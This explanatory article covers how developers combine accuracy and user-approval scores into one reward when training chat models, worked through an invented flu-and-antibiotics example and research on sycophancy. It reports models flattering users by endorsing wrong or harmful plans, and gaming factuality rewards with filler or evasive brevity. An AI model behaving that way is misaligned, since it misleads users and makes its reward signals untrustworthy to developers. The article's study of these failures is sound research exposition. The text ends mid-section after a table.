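# Combining Accuracy and User Approval in One Reward for Training AI Models

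## How a model is trained on a single reward

In training AI chat models, a reward is a number that scores an answer. Training adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The reward often reflects several considerations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for instance, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among those behind the company's reward signals. Scalarisation is any rule that turns several scores into the one number that training maximises.

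An accuracy signal is a score meant to track whether an answer is correct. It may come from a program that checks a calculation or from a comparison with a reference answer. An approval signal is a score meant to track whether people like the answer, and it may come from paid annotators or from the thumbs-up button in an app. The two signals often match because people often like correct answers, but they differ when someone likes an answer because it confirms a mistaken belief.

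### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a huge quantity of web text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, more carefully chosen data. The first round of fine-tuning is usually instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests paired with good responses. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this stage used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from just before ChatGPT, and about a million for Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024. Training on rewards comes next. By 2026, some developers were training a set of specialist models this way and then merging their skills into one final model.

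Training a model only to imitate text does not teach it to know about an error without repeating it, but a reward can. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Two terms recur from here on. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The base model is the policy as it stands just before training on the reward begins, so usually after instruction tuning. (Many writers keep "base model" for the purely pre-trained version.)

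### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

For most requests, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. A reward model is trained to score answers, usually from a large number of these human comparisons, and developers then use its scores to train another model. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, the developer adds a small layer with a single output to a language model, which then takes a prompt and an answer and produces one number.

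The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats each answer as having a hidden strength r, and people's choices as a noisy reflection of the difference in strength:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each comparison is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is about 0.13 if the reward model puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead and about 2.13 if it puts that answer 2 points behind, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction.

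The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the ideal trained policy unchanged. The size of a difference depends on how reliably annotators pick one answer over the other, not on how much is at stake, so a near-unanimous choice about a typo can produce a bigger difference than a divided one about a medical dose.

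Some rewards don't need a reward model. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes rewards given by a trained model from those that come directly from rules or tools, such as a test of whether a program compiles. A rule might return 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rest of training uses that number the same way it would use a reward model's score.

### The training objective and its solution

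Suppose the reward is now fixed. Telling the optimiser simply to maximise it would be risky, because the best policy would then produce the single top-scoring answer every time, including wherever the reward model had made an error. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the base model:

maximise: expected r(y) − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(policy(y) / base(y)) over answers y drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy shifts towards answers the base model would rarely give. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is used because it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the answers.

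The symbol β stands for optimisation pressure, as in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). A larger β weakens the penalty, so training moves the policy further towards high reward. Lambert and Rafailov et al. use β for the inverse quantity, so in their formulas a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point.

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the ideal policy is

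policy(y) = base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Call this distribution π\*, and rearrange its definition so that r(y) stands alone on one side. Substituting that expression for r(y) into the objective turns the whole thing into (1/β) × (log Z − KL(policy ‖ π\*)). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the policy equals π\*. So π\* is the maximum.

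Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b gives the odds between them after training, which are the base model's odds multiplied by exp(β × (r(a) − r(b))). An answer that the base model would never give keeps a probability of zero however high its reward, so in this idealised picture training only reweights what the model could already produce. When β is large, even a small difference in reward changes the odds a lot. A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.6 when β is 5 and by about 148 when β is 50.

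Real training only approximates this formula. Developers run an iterative algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Shapira and colleagues note comes close to the formula when it runs near convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Lambert adds that many developers now remove the penalty entirely when training models to reason on checkable problems. The ideal solution is then once again the top-scoring answer, and only the limited amount of training and the algorithm's caps on step size keep the model near where it began. Direct preference optimisation, proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, keeps the same penalised objective but does not use a separate reward model. It fits the policy directly to the comparisons, and the reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities.

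### Best-of-N and group normalisation

Best-of-N uses a reward without any further training. The system draws N answers from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N optimises more strongly for the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability under the base model by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher (assuming that ties are negligible). When N is 16, a top-ranked answer becomes 16 times as likely and a middle-ranked one almost never appears. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the scores, whereas the penalised objective also depends on the size of the gaps between them. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) nevertheless proves that, under certain assumptions, best-of-N approaches the ideal penalised policy as answers grow longer, provided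 N grows exponentially with their length.

Group normalisation belongs inside the training loop. Reinforcement learning proceeds by small updates. The algorithm samples an answer, works out which change to the model's parameters would make that answer more likely, and multiplies the change by a number that expresses how good the answer was. A raw reward serves badly as the multiplier, because if every answer earns something positive then every sampled answer gets a push upwards, the poor ones included. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others:

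advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Lambert points out that the division enlarges the updates on prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and one variant of the method omits it for that reason. The division can also change how much each part of a combined reward counts.

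All of these procedures require exactly one score per answer. In an update, a positive multiplier makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so a pair such as (+1, −1) doesn't determine which should happen. Best-of-N needs a highest-scoring answer, and with two scores per answer there may not be one. The exponential in the ideal solution and the subtraction in the Bradley-Terry formula also take single numbers. Wu describes rewards that consist of written critiques, which are more expressive than a number but may need extra processing before a learning algorithm can use them. According to the same survey, single numbers remain the most common format because they are simple and fit the algorithms.

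### Four answers to a user with flu

For example, suppose a user who has flu writes to a chat model, "I'll take antibiotics and be well by Friday. Good plan?" This is not a good plan. *Flu*, an NHS advice page, explains that antibiotics do not work on viral infections such as flu and will neither relieve the symptoms nor speed up recovery. *Healthy Habits*, from the CDC, gives the same advice and warns that the side effects of unnecessary antibiotics can still do harm.

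Suppose the model might give any of four answers, and two scorers have rated each from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Example wording | Accuracy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | "Great plan. Start today and you'll be fine by Friday." | 0 | 0.9 |
| Blunt correction | "No. Antibiotics don't work on flu." | 1 | 0.3 |
| Tactful correction | "Flu is miserable, and I see why you want it gone. Antibiotics won't speed it up, but rest, fluids and paracetamol can ease the symptoms." | 1 | 0.6 |
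| Vague | "Antibiotics help with some infections, so it depends. Look after yourself." | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Either column could serve as the reward by itself, and the ideal solution gives the probability of each answer after training. If the base model produces each answer a quarter of the time and β is 5, training on accuracy alone raises the blunt and tactful corrections to about 48% each, since their accuracy scores are the same, and lowers the agreeing answer to 0.3%. Training on approval alone puts the agreeing answer at 61%, the vague one at 22%, the tactful correction at 14% and the blunt one at 3%. The base model, the algorithm and β are the same in both runs, so the choice of reward alone determines whether the model almost always corrects the user or mostly endorses a useless course of antibiotics.

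Using both columns settles one comparison. The tactful correction is as accurate as the blunt one and users like it better, so anyone who cares about both signals will prefer it. The other comparisons are harder. Compared with the tactful correction, the vague answer scores 0.1 higher on approval and 0.5 lower on accuracy, while the agreeing answer scores 0.3 higher on approval and a full point lower on accuracy. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy a unit of approval is worth, which neither column shows.

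Most people would pick the tactful correction at once, drawing on facts that the table leaves out, such as what unnecessary antibiotics can do to a patient and what the user would want on learning the truth. The training algorithm receives this information only through the number. Lambert observes that a model of human preferences at best compresses a reward landscape of many dimensions into one scalar function, and the 0.9 in the approval column may already blend pleasure at the friendly tone with relief at hearing that the plan is fine. Combining the two columns adds a second compression, which requires the developer to make further assumptions.

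## What accuracy signals and approval signals measure

The flu table assigned each answer an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1. In real training, a procedure has to produce those numbers by comparing the answer with an external reference, such as a stored solution, a set of test cases or some web pages. An accuracy signal measures how well the answer matches that reference, so it is only as accurate as the reference.

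An accuracy signal also differs from a general rating of quality, although developers often use one in place of the other. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had a language model rate answers from 0 to 10, a common substitute for human annotators. Correcting a factual error in one answer raised its rating by only 0.1. When they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ratings of this kind, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

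### Answers that a program can check

The simplest accuracy signals apply to questions with one short answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward is 1 if the model's answer exactly matches the stored one, 0.1 if the model declines to answer, 0 if it answers wrongly and −0.2 if the checker cannot find an answer in the output. If declining also earned 0, the model would score better on average by guessing. For code, the checker runs the model's code on a set of tests.

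Accuracy signals from a checker are easy to produce, and a flattering tone doesn't affect them. Shapira and colleagues point out that a checker that favours wrong answers has been badly specified. By contrast, a bias in a reward learned from people's choices may accurately reflect a bias in the people themselves.

Accuracy signals are limited because they check only a small part of an answer. A checker whose answer key lists "paracetamol" rejects "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests don't include. A correct final number gets full marks even if two mistakes in the working cancelled out. "Do antibiotics work on flu?" has a one-word answer, so a model that replies "no" gets a reward of 1 regardless of any advice it adds.

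### Checking an answer claim by claim

For longer answers, researchers often use a judge that checks the factual claims separately. In VeriScore, a widely used tool, a language model extracts the claims, a search engine finds web pages about each one, and a language model decides whether those pages support it. The answer's factual precision is F/T, where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims.

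*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) explains that simpler methods fail here because no program can verify a page of prose, and a language model that gives one overall verdict may itself get facts wrong. Precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, ignores whatever the answer leaves out. An answer with one true claim has a precision of 1, higher than the 0.98 of an answer with 49 true claims and one false one. Getting one fact right is much easier than getting 50 right, so a model rewarded for precision can raise its reward by saying less.

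A model can also exploit a reward for the number of true claims by adding facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers also describe an extreme case in which a model answers every question by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article.

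Their reward therefore has three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's own, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator. This avoids division by zero, and it also costs very short answers some marks, since a single true claim now scores 0.5. The second term pays for detail, with diminishing returns. The third uses a language model to judge whether the answer is better overall than the one the base model would have given. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on several combinations and had a different, stronger model judge how often the results beat the original:

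| Terms in the reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

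Rewarding precision and detail produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Replacing the detail term with the preference term, which added a small amount of simulated approval, lowered precision by 6.4 points and raised the win rate by 17.5 points. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes adding a preference-trained reward model's score to a factuality reward to keep answers readable, along with a penalty for excessive length.

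*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines FactGRPO, a reward built from the same counts of supported and total claims, and finds that its relevance term contributes little. The reward rises with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but do not address the question. For every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler.

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a binary reward, which is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Training with it cut the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for training on VeriScore. On a benchmark where a language model stands in for human preference, the score changed little (54.7 to 53.9), while VeriScore training lowered it to 42.2. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell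 from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims stayed almost the same.

When the penalty for diverging from the base model was too weak, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned to give brief, uninformative answers, which contain little that evidence could contradict. This reward is also more lenient than VeriScore. It accepts anything the evidence doesn't contradict, including a false claim that the retrieved pages don't address, whereas VeriScore credits a claim only if the evidence supports it.

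### Omissions, framing and questions without a checkable answer

To catch omissions, a grader needs to know what a complete answer would contain. Reference-based grading gives it a reference answer or a list of points. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) notes that a reward for avoiding unsupported content gives no credit for covering more of what the user asked. It therefore also rewards answers for covering the required and optional points in a rubric for each question. *Enhancing Reliability* instead includes a penalty that is 1 when an answer is merely sufficient and 0 when it is rich and comprehensive.

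A rubric for the flu question might require answers to state that antibiotics do not work on flu, and list rest, fluids and the risk of side effects as optional points. The vague answer from the earlier example would then fail because it omits the required point, even though every sentence in it is defensible. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and someone has to write one for each question.

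Misleading framing is harder to catch, because truthfulness depends on what an answer conveys as a whole, and adding up verdicts on separate claims can miss that. For example, a reply might say, "Flu is miserable. Antibiotics are one of the great successes of medicine, and many people who start a course on Monday feel well by Friday." Each claim is true, so a judge that checks them one at a time would pass them all, but the user would come away believing that antibiotics cure flu.

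Some answers can't be checked against any document. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that answers "You did what's right for you." The answer flatters the user even though it contradicts the user's statement. To study agreement, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' claims into seven classes. An accuracy signal suits some classes, such as "valid" and "invalid", but not others, including claims on which experts disagree, claims that rest on faith or values, and reports of personal experience. For those, a developer must either leave accuracy out of the reward or use a judge's opinion in its place.

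### Whose approval, and of what

Approval signals differ in who is judging and what that person has at stake. Paid annotators compare answers under written guidelines, usually for questions they did not ask and replies they will not act on. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Annotators therefore judge what somebody else would or should want, and their judgements depend on the instructions as well as their own taste. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, objects that using such judgements trains models on "proxy preferences defined by researchers" and proposes learning from users directly.

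Users can rate their own conversations by pressing a thumbs-up button or leaving an emoji, such as the "Love" reaction that Meta has used as a reward. They know what they were hoping for, and their stake in the answer can make them more careful or less impartial. Users who rate an answer immediately haven't yet acted on its advice, so their rating can reflect how the answer reads but not how well the advice works.

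Developers infer approval from behaviour, such as continuing a chat or coming back the next day, without the user stating an opinion. Han and colleagues measured how ratings on a new user's first day related to whether that person was still active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, adjusted for factors such as the number of first-day prompts. Retention is also hard to trace to any particular answer, since people may return because the advice was sound, the app is convenient or they enjoy the company.

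Accuracy and approval signals don't measure whether the user benefited. Approval also differs from agreement, because people sometimes welcome a correction. Whether rewarding approval encourages sycophancy depends on which responses people approve of.

### When people approve of errors

People rate an answer lower when they notice an error in it, so approval differs from accuracy mainly when an error goes unnoticed or is welcome. A reader who cannot tell that a dose is wrong will rate the answer on its clarity. A user who hopes to hear that a plan is sound may like being told so even when it is false, and may have little reason to check. Better-informed annotators could catch the wrong dose, but the user would still enjoy hearing that the plan is sound.

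The best-known early evidence on what annotators reward is from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison became +1, 0 or −1, and a Bayesian logistic regression estimated how much each feature counted:

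P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is the comparison on a feature and α is that feature's effect. The formula is again the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in reward calculated from 23 readable features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not in its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

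That analysis does not separate true beliefs from false ones, and an answer that matches a correct belief deserves to win. Bhattacharjee and colleagues filled the gap by judging the validity of users' claims in three datasets. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more validating one and subtracted the share in which it was the less validating one, giving a gap in percentage points:

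| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the user's role | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Annotators prefer validation only weakly overall, and much of that preference is for validation that was warranted. This counts against the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. But the last column shows that people on Chatbot Arena, who were judging replies to their own messages, favoured validation most strongly when their moral claims were invalid, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less validating answer. Personal stake is a plausible reason for the difference, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions,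 so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding even warranted validation could teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated several replies to each. One reply only corrected the user, one corrected the user and explained why, and one agreed as persuasively as possible. They produced the agreeing reply by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to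 choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Those workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes reflect how hard the errors were to spot rather than a wish to be agreed with.

### When users hear that they are right

Cheng and colleagues, writing in *Science*, studied errors that users have reason to welcome. They gave 11 widely used models descriptions of things people had done or planned to do, and counted how often each model endorsed the action. On average, the models endorsed it 49% more often than humans did. On general requests for advice, the difference was 48%, apparently in percentage points, since the paper plots each model's gap above a human rate of 39%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum where the community had ruled the writer to be in the wrong. They endorsed the action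 in 47% of statements that described deception, illegality or other harms.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants compared affirming replies with disapproving ones. In two of them, people imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality, reported 6–9% more trust, and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. In the live chat, those who got affirming replies also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

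One experiment varied the tone of the reply separately from its content, and warmth had no significant effect on the quality ratings. Participants were approving of the agreement itself. They often called the affirming models "objective" or "fair", which suggests that people can welcome an error without noticing it.

In a letter to *Science*, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng criticised the human comparison, arguing that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not reflect real social life, in which people flatter each other too, as Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) reports. In their published reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single baseline is right, because people use the same model as adviser, editor and assistant. They defend their baseline, the judgement of outsiders with no stake in the conflict, as one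 reasonable expectation, and say that a second baseline of online crowdworkers gave similar results. Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure but not the experiments, which compared ratings of two kinds of reply without using a human baseline. However, no participant in the experiments received a neutral reply, so the ratings show only a preference for affirmation over disapproval. The experiments also covered only brief exchanges, and in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, says that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

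A later experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral option. In it, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

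More agreement does not always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was correct in the end 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default, which was already quite agreeable. The policy questions had no correct answer, so no participant knowingly preferred a falsehood. The study also did not vary tone separately from agreement, so the accuracy-first version's lower ratings may partly reflect its tone.

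Users' approval can also change once they notice that they have been praising sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' posts about ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9.5% of discussions and positive feelings in about 10%. ChatGPT's encouragement had convinced one user that a project would succeed, but the user lost that confidence after learning that the model tended to please users. A thumbs-up given before such a discovery stays in the training data.

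### Two values or two measurements

The case for combining the signals depends on how they relate to a good answer. One view is that accuracy and satisfaction are separate things worth having, each measured by one signal. Another is that only a good answer is worth having, and both signals measure it imperfectly. One way to tell which view fits is to ask whether the user would still approve after learning every relevant fact. If so, the approval may reflect something of real worth to the user; otherwise it was a measurement error.

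In the flu example, the agreeing answer had an approval score of 0.9. By Friday the user is likely to still be ill, perhaps with side effects, and would withdraw most of that approval on learning why. The score was therefore a poor measure of how much the answer helped. Even if a few days of optimism have some value, few users would accept a useless course of antibiotics to get them.

The tactful correction also scored higher on approval than the blunt one, but a fully informed user would probably still prefer it, because it is kinder and just as accurate. Here approval measures a real benefit that the accuracy score leaves out. The approval scores therefore include both a mistake about medicine and a sound preference about manners. The choice of the sycophantic system for its understanding could reflect either kind of judgment. Feeling understood may be a real benefit, or people may have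 felt understood only because the system agreed with them.

Suppose a user asks for a letter of condolence to a friend whose father has died, and the model offers a formal draft and a plainer, warmer one. The user prefers the warmer draft. No document could show that this preference is wrong, because how the user wants to sound to a friend is largely up to the user. Accuracy still matters a little, since the letter must get the father's name right and shouldn't invent memories of him. For tone, the user's approval is close to being the standard itself. But the friend, who will read the letter, doesn't rate it. If the aim is to comfort the friend, the user's approval is again a measurement of whether the letter will do that, although the user is well placed to judge.

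If accuracy and satisfaction are separate values, the weight w represents how much accuracy a developer would give up for a certain amount of satisfaction, and a developer might defend using the same w for every question. If the signals are two measurements, w should reflect how reliable each one is for the question at hand. Approval would then get very little weight on whether antibiotics treat flu, which most users can't judge from the answer, and a lot on the tone of a letter. When the signals disagree, a developer who treats them as values has to decide how much of each to give up. But if they are measurements, at least one of them is wrong, and averaging them can be worse than finding out which one is wrong.

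## Rules for turning two scores into one

Training needs one number per answer, whether a developer regards accuracy and approval as two values or as two measurements. The rules for combining them differ mainly in how much high approval can make up for low accuracy. Researchers devised most of these rules for other pairs of goals, such as safe and helpful answers or correct and fast code. Applying them to the four flu answers, with accuracy in place of safety, is an imperfect analogy because a model can always be safe by refusing but may not know enough to be accurate.

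### The weighted sum

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, in which w is the share given to approval:

reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

Jang, Kim and colleagues point out in *Personalized Soups* (2023) that once the weights are fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single objective. The factuality reward of Chen and colleagues is a weighted sum, except that an answer in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its other scores. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) gives a weight of 0.2 to correct formatting, 0.3 to passing tests and 0.5 to code quality. With these weights, a correctly formatted program that fails every test but has a perfect quality score gets 0.7, more than one that passes every test but has a quality score below 0.4.

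For the flu answers, the reward depends on w as follows:

| Answer | Reward | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 0.9w | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Blunt correction | 1 − 0.7w | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Tactful correction | 1 − 0.4w | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Vague | 0.5 + 0.2w | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The tactful correction scores higher until 1 − 0.4w equals 0.9w, which happens at w = 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Above that, the agreeing answer scores higher. At weight w, one unit of accuracy is worth (1 − w)/w units of approval. Switching from the tactful correction to the agreeing answer gains 0.3 units of approval and loses one unit of accuracy, so it raises the reward only when (1 − w)/w is below 0.3.

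The higher the optimisation pressure β, the more abruptly the trained model changes as w changes. Suppose again that the base model gives each answer a quarter of the time. When β is 5, the ideal policy already agrees with the user 9% of the time at w = 0.5, and at the switching point it gives the agreeing and tactful answers 32% of the time each. When β is 50, a developer who tried weights in steps of 0.1 would see false agreement jump from 1% at w = 0.7 to 84% at w = 0.8. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, describe this as a general problem. Evenly spaced weights tend to produce models that bunch together in some places and leave gaps in others, so they propose estimating where the behaviour changes fastest and choosing more weights there.

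A weighted sum also lets a model raise its score through whichever terms are easiest to improve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward for an AI agent in which correctness was one of five terms, alongside measures of good behaviour such as low cost and avoiding redundant steps. The sum improved behaviour compared with rewarding correctness alone. But looking like a good agent is often easier than being right, and the paper concludes that the sum "describes a good agent without requiring one". Similarly, a model rewarded for both accuracy and approval could raise its score by learning a pleasant tone, if that is easier than learning medicine.

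### A Pareto-optimal answer that no weight selects

An answer is Pareto-optimal if no other available answer scores higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other. The blunt correction is not Pareto-optimal, because the tactful one is equally accurate and better liked. The other three answers are. The vague answer is more accurate than the agreeing one and better liked than the tactful one, but it never has the highest weighted sum, because it beats the agreeing answer only when w is below 0.71 and the tactful one only when w is above 0.83.

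A graph shows why the vague answer never wins, whatever the value of w. With accuracy on the horizontal axis and approval on the vertical axis, a straight line from the agreeing answer at (0, 0.9) to the tactful correction at (1, 0.6) passes through (0.5, 0.75). The vague answer, at (0.5, 0.7), lies below it. For a given w, the points with the same reward also form a straight line. As this second line moves towards higher rewards, the last answer it touches is the winner. It always passes the vague answer before it reaches at least one of the other two.

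Without the tactful correction, the vague answer lies above the line from the agreeing answer to the blunt correction at (1, 0.3), because approval at the line's halfway point is only 0.6. The vague answer then wins for any w between about 0.56 and 0.71. The effect of a weight therefore depends on which answers the base model can give. At w = 0.6, for example, a tactful correction gets the highest reward if the model can write one, and the vague answer does if it can't.

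A weighted sum can miss a Pareto-optimal option, which is a defect when that option is the one people want. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but a weighted sum may never choose it. Missing the vague answer in the flu example matters less, because few people would want that answer.

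Developers who want such compromises can use a Tchebycheff rule, which measures how far each score falls short of an ideal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is an accuracy of 1 and an approval of 0.9, this rule picks the vague answer for any w between about 0.63 and 0.83. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocating resources between competing goals, found that a smoothed version of the rule was the most robust when many good compromises lay below such lines. The rule's drawback is that someone has to specify or estimate the ideal.

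The result is different if the options are whole policies and the scores are averages over many answers. A policy that gives the agreeing answer half the time and the tactful correction half the time has an average accuracy of 0.5 and an average approval of 0.75, which beats always giving the vague answer. The better average does not help users who receive a false answer, however. Because policies can mix the two answers in any proportion, their average scores can fall anywhere on the straight line between the two answers' scores. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that weighted sums can therefore recover any Pareto-optimal combination of averages, and Jiang and colleagues show that this also holds for training with a KL penalty, under standard assumptions.

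### The product and the minimum

Multiplying the scores prevents high approval from rescuing an answer with no accuracy at all. OpenAI uses this rule for safety. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which went into GPT-5:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response that severely violates the safety policy scores 0 for safety and so earns no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline violation loses part of its reward. Indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, also raises the helpfulness score. The tactful correction gives similar help by suggesting other ways to ease the symptoms.

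In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's in 30%. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because the comparison model had a different kind of safety training.

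Another rule takes the lower of the two scores. The table applies both rules to the flu answers, along with a softened product:

| Answer | Product | Minimum | Softened product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt correction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Tactful correction | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Vague | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

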